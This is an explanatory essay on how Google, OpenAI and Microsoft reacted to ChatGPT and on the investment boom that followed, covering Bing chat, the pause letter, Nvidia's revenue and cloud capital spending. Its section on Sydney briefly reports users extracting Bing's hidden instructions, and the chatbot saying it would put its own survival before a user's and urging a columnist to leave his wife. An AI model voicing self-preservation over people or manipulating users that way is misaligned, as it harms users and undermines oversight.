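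What happened next depended partly on whether Google acted to protect its search advertising or because it had formed a new view of AI. A company defending search needs a chatbot and better search results, which it can build with existing models, whereas one that has come to expect much more from AI has a reason to train far larger models.

The early evidence suggests that Google was mostly defending its search business. Grant and Metz quote an executive who called the effort make or break for Google's future, and their article is largely about search. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up, told them that users who get a perfect answer to each query "won't click on any ads". By May 2023 Google's distribution was also under threat, as The New York Times reported that Samsung was considering a different default search engine for its phones. Concern for advertising had helped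 to keep LaMDA from the public while no rival had a popular chatbot, but the same concern made Google move quickly once OpenAI had one.

Court records suggest that Google's alarm was about a longer-term threat rather than an immediate one. The liability trial in the US government's antitrust case against Google took place in late 2023, well after the alarm, yet the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) notes that no witness at that trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. Google had an incentive to bring up such a threat, because a company with dangerous new rivals looks less like a monopolist. However, the case concerned conduct that began long before ChatGPT, so lawyers may not have thought the subject relevant. At the remedies hearing in 2025, by contrast, the first witness's testimony focused on generative AI.

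The losses Google feared had not arrived by then either. The court found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, and Google's search revenue rose 15% in the third quarter of 2025, to $56.56 billion, according to Big Technology. The alarm may still have been necessary, because Google had been adding AI to its search results since 2022 and might have lost more users otherwise.

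Pichai gave more weight to a change of view. He told *Hard Fork* that Google had followed OpenAI's models closely and that he was surprised by how people received ChatGPT, but not by OpenAI's progress. He said Google had paid more attention to how such models go wrong, while users saw their potential. Pichai, who had access to comparable models, was describing a jump in perceived usefulness without a jump in capability. His account also links the two motives, because a chatbot could threaten search only if many people found it useful, and until December 2022 Google had doubted that they would overlook its mistakes.

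Google's case is strong evidence that a jump in perceived usefulness leads to earlier releases, but weaker evidence that it speeds up AI progress by increasing the inputs to research. The memo, the recording and the slides, as reported, are about products and staff. The merger and Gemini show that the response eventually reached model development, but by then Google was also reacting to GPT-4 and Bing, and Alphabet's capital expenditure had separate causes.

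### OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025

Three years later, on 1 December 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" to put more resources into improving ChatGPT, according to a report by The Information cited by Goldman. The company would delay other projects, including its plans for advertising. Unlike Google's chief executive, Altman used the phrase himself, although the public evidence is again a leaked memo.

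Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and put it into many of its products, including search, on the first day. The model did well on tests of mathematics, code and reasoning about text and images. Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini in October. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and because a weekly count leaves out people who visit only once or twice a month, the gap in monthly users was more than 150 million.

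Investors had already begun to react. Fortune (2025) reported a week before the memo that Alphabet had gained nearly $1 trillion in market value since mid-October, while SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, had fallen to a two-month low on worries about Gemini. Gemini was only part of the reason for Alphabet's gain, since Warren Buffett had also bought a stake and Meta was reportedly in talks to use Google's AI chips. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, so it had more reason to care what investors thought than Google had in 2022. The week before the memo, Altman had warned staff of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds".

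The two alarms had different triggers. In 2022, Google faced a popular product built on technology it largely possessed, and its managers had misjudged demand. In 2025, OpenAI faced a rival with a stronger model and a way to deliver it to billions of people, so a real gain in capability explains much more of the second alarm. Google was also trying to protect its existing advertising income, whereas OpenAI postponed advertising income it hoped to earn.

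In his memo, Altman promised to release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI must have done nearly all the work on that model before the alarm, so the alarm affected its release date at most. Altman added that the experience of using ChatGPT still needed major improvements, which a higher test score would not provide. Gemini continued to gain users over the following months. By May 2026, Google put the number of regular users at 900 million, more than double the number a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

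## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the Bing chat rollout

On 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI announced a new investment from Microsoft, which press reports put at $10 billion. Two weeks later Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft had been working towards both steps for months, though they look like responses to ChatGPT.

### A race with Google since 2019

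Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with computing in 2016 but at first saw little reason to spend heavily on the lab. In 2017 OpenAI wanted far more computing to train a system for the video game Dota 2, and a Microsoft executive told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that the cost made the deal a "non-starter". This account comes from GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case, so they give only a partial picture.

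Google's progress changed Microsoft's mind. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, a 2019 email exchange that became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Microsoft knew the design of BERT, Google's 340-million-parameter language model, but needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months by then, and Scott could see the results in its products. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning.

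Nadella forwarded Scott's email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft committed $1 billion the next month. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition. Scott wrote privately, more than a year before the government sued Google, so his email is better evidence of motive than executives' courtroom testimony. He was reacting to what Google's models could do, and Microsoft therefore believed it was losing an AI race three years before most people had heard of one.

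In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but it did not disclose this until January 2023. Outsiders therefore saw a $1 billion investment in 2019 followed by a $10 billion one in 2023, which made the increase look more sudden than it was.

### How the $10 billion came about

By April 2022 Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony in the Musk case in May 2026. Nadella wrote in an internal email that month that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built the personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* attributes Microsoft's rise and IBM's decline to that decision. He sent the email seven months before ChatGPT came out, and before Microsoft had seen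 GPT-4.

Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in notes from the time that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion. The companies began negotiating that summer.

OpenAI also gave Microsoft early access to GPT-4 that summer. Jordi Ribas, who runs Bing, calls the model "game-changing" in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* and says it was much more powerful than the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT. Nadella told *Wired* that first using GPT-4 was his decisive moment, according to Asia Business Daily's *All In on Translation Reporting*. He tests translation systems on poems by the Persian poet Rumi, and GPT-4 impressed him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that advances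 the company had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023.

All three men were promoting Microsoft's AI products when they gave these accounts, which is a reason to discount their superlatives. But they agree that Microsoft's leaders were excited about a large gain in capability months before ChatGPT excited the public. Those leaders had access to the stronger model.

Reports from October 2022 are the most reliable evidence on the deal's timing, because hindsight about ChatGPT cannot have influenced them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) summarizes stories that The Information and the Wall Street Journal published on 20 October, almost six weeks before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft and OpenAI had hoped to complete the deal by the end of 2022, according to a Semafor report cited in The Financial Gazette's *Microsoft is reportedly in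 talks to pump another $10 billion*.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) described Microsoft's investment only as "multi-year" and "multi-billion dollar". The $10 billion figure came from press reports, including *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023). Testimony in 2026 supported that figure, and Quartz (2026) lists investments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

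### What ChatGPT added to the deal

ChatGPT may still have helped to close the deal. Microsoft invested even though OpenAI's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million, less than a third of the target Altman had described to his staff. Microsoft may have accepted ChatGPT's popularity, in place of revenue, as proof that people wanted the technology. Alternatively, GPT-4 may already have made the target unimportant, or Microsoft may only ever have used the target as a bargaining tool. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

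The chatbot probably also raised OpenAI's valuation. In January 2023 the company was discussing a sale of existing shares at a valuation of about $29 billion, which Fortune (2023) describes as more than double its earlier value. The Information had reported an earlier value of nearly $20 billion, so the rise might have been closer to 45%. Either increase would be remarkable after a year in which technology shares had fallen sharply. A higher valuation means that an investor gets a smaller share of the company for the same money, but it does not by itself give OpenAI more money to spend on chips.

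In the same month, Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the target appeared in planning documents from early 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Without an earlier projection for comparison, it is unclear whether ChatGPT had made Microsoft more optimistic. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

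The investment also added less to the inputs for AI research than its size suggests. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. Some of what OpenAI gained therefore came from other researchers.

Without ChatGPT, then, Microsoft would probably have made an investment of similar size at around the same time. ChatGPT's effect is easier to see in how hard Microsoft pushed to make money from it. In mid-January Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for the chatbot, and said that "sooner is best". Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers it had. Altman replied that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI launched a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February.

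### The launch of Bing chat

Bing chat also started with GPT-4. Ribas says that seeing the model in the summer of 2022 prompted his team to look for ways to combine it with search. On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, so it cannot answer questions about recent events. Microsoft built a system called Prometheus to solve this problem. When a user asks a question, the system's Orchestrator component generates a series of search queries and runs them through Bing. The language model then writes an answer from the results, with links to the pages it used. Microsoft calls this method grounding, and expected it to make answers more accurate and more up to date.

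Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced Bard. In its launch post, Microsoft estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches went unanswered, because people were using search engines for things the engines were not designed to do. It opened a limited preview with a waiting list and promised to expand the preview to millions of people within weeks.

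At the launch event, Nadella said, "A race starts today," as quoted in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. He told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance" and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft had little to lose in search. Google held 93% of the world search market, according to StatCounter figures quoted by Gruber (2023), and Bing had about 3%. Microsoft told investors on launch day that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue. Google stood to lose revenue and had to pay more to answer the searches it kept. Microsoft could therefore hurt Google even if Bing gained few users.

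ChatGPT probably affected the Bing chat launch more than the investment. It had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, and it gave journalists a reason to care about Bing. But Microsoft already had the model and the project. There is no public record of its original target date, so it is unclear how much sooner Bing chat came out because of ChatGPT.

### Sydney

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney on users in India since late 2021, according to the news article *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. In November 2022, users there complained that it was rude, describing almost exactly the behavior that people elsewhere would report three months later. The early tests must have used an older model, since Microsoft did not see GPT-4 until 2022.

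Within days of the February launch, users got the chatbot to reveal its codename and Microsoft's hidden instructions. The chatbot argued with one user that the year was still 2022, and told a student who had published its instructions that it would put its own survival before his. The best-known conversation appeared in The New York Times on 16 February. Over two hours, the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

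The next day, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It began to relax the limits within a week, but they were still in force when gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it integrated OpenAI's GPT model into Bing* came out. Ribas's explanation was that very long sessions can confuse the model and lead to a tone Microsoft did not intend. This is plausible, because once an exchange has become hostile or romantic, the most likely continuation is more of the same, and a short session gives that tone less time to build up.

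Nobody came to serious harm, and many users enjoyed Sydney. The episode still matters as evidence about testing, because ordinary users found the fault within about a week by talking to the chatbot for longer than Microsoft had planned.

### Did competition shorten testing?

Ribas wrote that his team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the laboratory. Microsoft meant this as an argument for early release, but it was also an admission that months of internal testing had missed, or failed to fix, a problem that users in India had described in November.

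The timing of GPT-4's release supports the same conclusion. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and says it then spent six months making it safer before releasing it on 14 March 2023. By then, Microsoft had been offering a version of it to the public through Bing for five weeks, though it confirmed only that day that Bing had been running on GPT-4.

At least one Microsoft executive favored moving quickly. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Sam Schillace, a technology executive, had told colleagues by email that worrying at that moment about things they could fix later would be a fatal error. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product often wins in the long run. He wrote this after the Bing launch, however, so it shows his view of the race but not that anyone cancelled a test.

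Some of the carelessness came before ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed it. The Next Web mentions trial testimony about an Indian launch without safety-board review, but it names GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, and may have merged two incidents. The tests took place in 2022, before there was any public race, so Microsoft might have released Sydney too early even without one.

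The evidence that competition shortened testing is therefore weaker for Microsoft than for Google, whose slides described a lower standard and a faster approval route. Proving it for Microsoft would require an earlier schedule that included more testing, or a decision to launch despite a known fault because of a rival, and neither has become public. Competition probably discouraged Microsoft from waiting, since press reports in January had revealed Google's plans for a search engine with chatbot features.

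### What Microsoft gained

Bing's share of the search market barely moved in 2023. StatCounter put it at about 3% worldwide in January and about 3.4% at the end of the year. StatCounter counts visits that search engines send to other websites, so it misses people who read a chatbot's answer and click on nothing. By Microsoft's own count, Bing passed 100 million daily users in March 2023. But if Bing had taken many searches from Google, some of those searches would have led to clicks on links, and Bing's share would have risen more.

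In October 2023 Nadella testified for the government in its antitrust case against Google that the company's hold on search was as strong as ever. *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) contrasts his despondent tone in court with his boasts eight months earlier. Microsoft stood to benefit from a ruling against Google, so Nadella had a reason to sound defeated. He also described his earlier confidence as "exuberance" (*Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*, The Decoder, 2023), and the market figures support that description.

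Satya Nadella did get the reaction he wanted from Google, which released Bard within weeks. A company can evidently start a race and change the market leader's behavior without winning the customers it hoped for.

Microsoft did far better from its stake in OpenAI than it did in search. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship. OpenAI had also promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion during the trial, which made Microsoft's 27% stake worth about $230 billion, two and a half times the return in Smith's memo. Companies deciding whether to invest in AI had more reason to notice this result than the one in search.

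### The call for a pause

A movement to slow AI development also emerged in these months. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter also objected to the competition between laboratories, which it called an "out-of-control race".

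The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, although the organisers removed some forged names in the first days. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. In a YouGov poll in April, 69% of American adults supported such a pause.

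No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI could therefore have met the letter's central demand for a while with little change to its plans, but it did not commit to a pause. Musk registered a new AI company, X.AI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and announced it in July.

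A company can join a race without anyone's cooperation, but it may fall behind if it pauses alone. The letter's threshold increased this risk for OpenAI, because competitors with weaker models could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. Critics also warned of an overhang. If companies kept buying chips during the six-month pause, they could start much larger training runs as soon as it ended, which would quickly make up much of the lost progress.

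Calls for restraint had more success in politics. In May 2023 Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. None of these measures required a developer to stop training a model. The letter's role in bringing them about is as hard to establish as ChatGPT's effect on investment, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed many politicians directly.

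## Money and chips committed after ChatGPT

Google and Microsoft changed their product plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but data-centre spending responded much more slowly. In 2023, the first full year after the release, the combined capital expenditure of the five companies that build most AI data centres was slightly lower than in 2022. For 2026 they planned to spend about five times as much. Share prices and venture capital rose before chip sales, and total capital expenditure rose last.

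### Share prices and venture money

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) used employees' occupations to estimate how much of each listed US company's work a language model could help with or take over. After ChatGPT's release, the most exposed companies earned daily stock returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than the least exposed. Over ten trading days, that adds up to a gap of about 4%, a large reaction to the release of a free research demo.

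The study covers companies that might use AI, so it measures beliefs about usefulness more directly than it measures willingness to pay for data centres. Other news from the same weeks, such as reports on inflation and interest rates, could also have favoured companies with many programmers and office workers. Because the study compares two groups of companies, it cannot show whether investors expected profits to rise overall.

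Investors took longer to bid up Nvidia, which stood to gain most from orders for AI chips. Its shares ended December 2022 lower than on the day ChatGPT came out, then roughly doubled by late May 2023. Investors apparently needed months to realize that a popular chatbot meant large chip sales, or to see evidence of the orders.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* also put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure. That rise overstates how much investment ChatGPT added. Private investment in AI as a whole fell over the same period, so investors were partly moving money from other kinds of AI. Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, which the two companies had been negotiating since before ChatGPT, would also make up 40% of the generative total if the Index counted all of it.

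### Nvidia's forecast of May 2023

Nvidia's data-centre business, which includes its AI chips, had stopped growing by the time ChatGPT came out. The table shows its revenue before and after the release. The figures for 2022, January 2023 and January 2024 are calculated from growth rates Nvidia reported and a total of $15 billion for the year to January 2023, given in Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock at a Glance*.

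| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | 3.8 |
| October 2022 | 3.8 |
| January 2023 | 3.6 |
| April 2023 | 4.3 |
| July 2023 | 10.3 |
| October 2023 | 14.5 |
| January 2024 | 18.4 |
| April 2024 | 22.6 |

The quarter to January 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first two months, is the weakest in the table. On 24 May 2023, Nvidia (2023) forecast total revenue of $11 billion for the quarter to July, 53% more than the $7.19 billion it had just reported. Its shares jumped about 25%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for First Quarter Fiscal 2024* (2023).

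Nvidia's total revenue came to $13.5 billion, more than forecast. Morningstar's analysts, whose job was to follow the company, underestimated the boom even after it had started. They had raised their estimates in response to the forecast but still expected only $7.6 billion from data centres that quarter, and the actual figure was $10.3 billion. They also expected annual data-centre revenue to double by 2024, but it more than tripled in 2023 alone.

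Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, attributed the forecast to "a steep increase in demand related to generative AI and large language models", according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*. She said the company had arranged for substantially more supply in the second half of the year. CRN traces the spending to ChatGPT, but in the remarks it quotes, Kress refers to the technology rather than the product.

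Nvidia doubled its sales so quickly that some of the chips must already have been in production when the orders came in, because advanced chips take months to make. The company had also introduced a new and more expensive chip, the H100, in 2022, and would have sold some of these even without a chatbot boom. ChatGPT therefore accounts for only part of the increase in Nvidia's revenue, though a new chip alone rarely makes sales grow fivefold in a year.

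Part of the increase also came from higher prices. Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to rise from 64.6% to 68.6% in a single quarter. Its forecast implied that production costs would rise by about 36% while revenue rose by 53%. Revenue growth is therefore a poor guide to growth in the number of chips. A more expensive chip can do more work, though, so the gap between revenue and cost growth does not measure a loss of computing power.

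### Why total spending stayed flat in 2023

The sudden rise in chip sales is not visible in the cloud companies' total spending that year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collected capex figures from five companies' annual reports. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and the 2026 figures are forecasts, mostly from the companies themselves.

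| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The companies' combined capital expenditure in 2021 was about $127 billion, based on similar definitions in their annual reports. Capex therefore grew by roughly a fifth in 2022, stalled in 2023 and rose by 51% in 2024. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their 2023 figures include only the first six or seven months after ChatGPT's release. This makes the spending response look somewhat later than it was.

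Amazon accounts for the whole decline. It was cutting back on warehouses and its delivery network, which it had expanded during the pandemic. The other four companies together spent about 6% more in 2023 than in 2022, even though Meta's purchases of property and equipment fell from $31.2 billion to $27.0 billion. (The table shows $28 billion for Meta in 2023 because its figures from that year onwards also include some lease payments.)

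AI took a larger share of this flat total. The companies do not report AI spending separately, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the same problem in AI statistics generally. Nvidia's sales allow a rough estimate. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale customers accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If their share was similar earlier, they bought about $8 billion of Nvidia's products in 2022 and $27 billion in 2023, equal to about 5% and 18% of the five companies' capex.

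The estimate applies a 2026 share to 2023, and Nvidia's financial year runs about a month behind the calendar year. Still, the direction is hard to doubt, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by more than $30 billion while the five companies' spending fell by $5 billion. Much of the money for chips was probably coming out of other budgets, so ChatGPT's effect was not visible in total capex at the end of 2023, and Nvidia's revenue alone exaggerated the growth of investment in computing.

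### From order to working data centre

Companies could change what they bought much more easily than they could expand. A cloud company with spare space and electricity can order AI servers instead of ordinary ones, but once that space is full, it needs new buildings and power connections.

Packaging was an early bottleneck. Manufacturers make AI chips by mounting the processor next to stacks of fast memory on a shared base, and in 2023 nearly all of Nvidia's best chips depended on a version of this process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In September of that year, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' needs for this packaging and expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. Nvidia's 2023 sales therefore reflect both TSMC's packaging capacity and customer demand.

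Delivered equipment also takes time to bring into operation. Nvidia's management told analysts in May 2023 that an inexperienced customer could need months, according to transcript extracts on CapEdge. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest cloud companies, which have more experience, needed about one month in 2026 to bring Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production, half as long as for the previous generation.

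Buildings take much longer, as recent contracts show. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed to pay for a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will begin leasing them in 2028 and 2029. Microsoft's leases that had yet to begin grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and some of them start as late as the 2031 financial year. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capex for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a shortage can hold back spending as well as the computing it buys.

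These delays might explain why spending accelerated over several years instead of jumping once. In the usual economic model of adjustment costs, a company that suddenly wants more capital invests most heavily at the start and then slows down. Wachter and Wachter point out that AI capital spending has done the opposite. They name manufacturing lead times and power infrastructure as important constraints that the usual model leaves out.

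Another explanation is that executives raised their expectations repeatedly as models improved. In that case, ChatGPT accounts for only the first step, whereas under the first explanation much of the spending of 2024 and 2025 could be a late effect of the shock of 2022–23. Annual capex totals are consistent with both explanations. Orders for chips and buildings would help distinguish between them, because a late effect requires large commitments in 2023, but cloud companies published far less about such commitments then than they do now.

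### Growth up to late 2026

Epoch AI's figure of 70% annual growth in hyperscaler capex since GPT-4's release covers both cash spending and new finance leases (long leases that work much like purchases on credit), which makes the companies' figures comparable. Including these leases is one reason its total of nearly $500 billion for 2025 is higher than Wachter and Wachter's $381 billion.

This growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, capex grew by 59% a year between 2023 and 2025, but by only 35% a year between 2022 and 2025, because the longer period includes the flat year. Epoch AI's series starts during the lull, so its 70% describes the boom once it was under way and should not be attributed entirely to ChatGPT or GPT-4.

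Capex grew faster after 2023 than in 2022, when it rose by about a fifth, and its growth did not settle at a steady rate. It rose by 51% in 2024 and by 69% in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion, 93% more than a year earlier, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Fitzgerald, who includes finance leases, puts the same companies' capex at more than $515 billion for the nine months and more than $210 billion for the third quarter. They spent nearly as much in that quarter as in the whole of 2024, and six months' spending at that pace would exceed their total for 2025.

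For the full year, the four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion. Oracle plans to spend another $50–65 billion, depending on the estimate. Epoch AI had calculated that the five would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the 70% trend continued, and noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. The companies have since raised their planned spending enough to meet or slightly exceed the trend.

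Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 25 times its level in the quarter before the May 2023 forecast. Tom's Hardware reports that sales to hyperscale companies rose by 71% in a year, while sales to smaller AI cloud providers and to industrial and other business customers rose by 195% and made up 44% of the total. Capex figures for the largest cloud companies therefore leave out a growing part of the investment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Elon Musk's xAI and four specialised cloud providers together spent $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, in addition to the totals in their table.

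### What the spending implies about beliefs

Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School and an investment professional at Point72, try to infer from the spending what executives must believe. They assume that a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. In their model, if AI capital becomes m times as productive, a company reaches that point with m times as much capital. They can therefore use the size of an investment surge to calculate the m that would justify it.

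The first step is to estimate the capital the companies had before the boom. The paper assumes that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year and that the $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced this loss. The initial stock, K, is then 155 / 0.25, or $620 billion. In the first year of the boom, the companies replace the usual depreciation and expand their stock from K to mK. In each of the next three years, they replace 25% of the larger stock. Total investment over the four years is therefore

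K × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m)

Wachter and Wachter expect capex of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. At that level, the companies are investing as if AI capital had become about 2.7 times as productive at some point before 2024.

About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is the forecast for 2026 and an estimate for 2027, for which no company had given official guidance. Even if spending in 2027 only equals the forecast for 2026, m is still about 2.4. The starting stock is a larger uncertainty. The $155 billion also paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services, so the true stock of AI capital was smaller and the implied m is larger.

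The more serious problem is that executives may be investing for reasons other than their view of AI's productivity, or that their view may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter say that the method identifies the boom managers believe in, whether or not it has happened. They also consider a race in which several companies compete for a prize that only one can win. Each may invest as if it will win, and together they build too much. To test for this, they repeat the calculation for each company as though it were the only survivor. The results run from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even a company that expects to win must believe AI has become much more productive. The test does not cover a company that invests mainly out of fear of losing its existing business, as Google seems to have done with Bard.

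The paper measures how far perceived usefulness had moved, but it doesn't date the move precisely or identify its cause, so it can't show how much was due to ChatGPT. GPT-4 and the first year of chatbot revenue also came before 2024 and may have contributed. The belief in AI's usefulness may be correct, since the 2.7 figure estimates expected productivity, not how far expectations were exaggerated.

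The model also predicts that one jump in perceived usefulness raises the level of spending and causes a temporary overshoot. Spending falls back once companies have the capital they want, because they then only need to replace what wears out. It keeps growing only if expectations keep rising. With no further productivity gains, annual AI investment settles at $441 billion after 2030, nearly three times the 2022 level but well below the forecast for 2026. With one more gain of the same size it settles at $1,186 billion, and with two at $3,192 billion. The paper assigns these scenarios probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, assuming an even chance of a further gain in each of two years.

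### Rival explanations

Technology shares fell heavily in 2022, so part of their later rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway, but this does not explain the chip orders well. In the quarter when Nvidia's data-centre revenue set a record and the company made its famous forecast, its revenue from gaming chips was 38% lower than a year earlier. A general recovery should have helped sales of both kinds of chips. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2024 Earnings* describes demand for data-centre chips as the main reason Nvidia escaped a broader slump in technology spending. A recovery also does not explain the growth in cloud capex, which had not collapsed in 2022.

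The CHIPS Act, which the US passed in August 2022 to subsidise domestic chip factories, cannot explain why Microsoft or Meta wanted more AI chips in 2023, although the timing roughly fits. Its money goes mainly to chip manufacturers, while the capex in the table is spending by companies that buy chips. The law may eventually increase the supply of AI chips. Carpinelli and colleagues note that some US plants have started production with its help, but that Asian companies still run most of the factories.

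GPT-4 is much harder to rule out as a cause, because it followed ChatGPT so closely. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by about 18% in the quarter to April 2023 and by 141% in the next, after both releases. Buyers usually order chips months before delivery, so the sales figures cannot show how much each release contributed. Even a complete list of orders might not settle this, because companies would have bought the same chips to match ChatGPT as to train a GPT-4 competitor.

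Revenue explains AI investment better each year. In the third quarter of 2026, sales at Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A company with paying customers waiting for capacity can justify a data centre by current demand. The case for a direct ChatGPT effect is therefore strongest for 2023 and perhaps 2024, when companies were ordering far more chips than their AI revenue could justify. After that, ChatGPT's effect is mostly indirect, through the products and businesses that the early investment made possible.

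ChatGPT probably caused companies to buy more AI chips in 2023 than they would have otherwise, but GPT-4 would probably have triggered similar orders within months even without ChatGPT. The evidence that ChatGPT caused the later growth of several hundred billion dollars a year is much weaker.

### How the surge could reverse

US telecommunications companies went through a comparable surge in the late 1990s. They laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that many of them expected to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. They had borrowed much of the money. When revenue failed to keep up, lenders withdrew, investment collapsed and several large operators went bankrupt. Internet users later filled much of the fibre, but too late for the companies that had paid for it.

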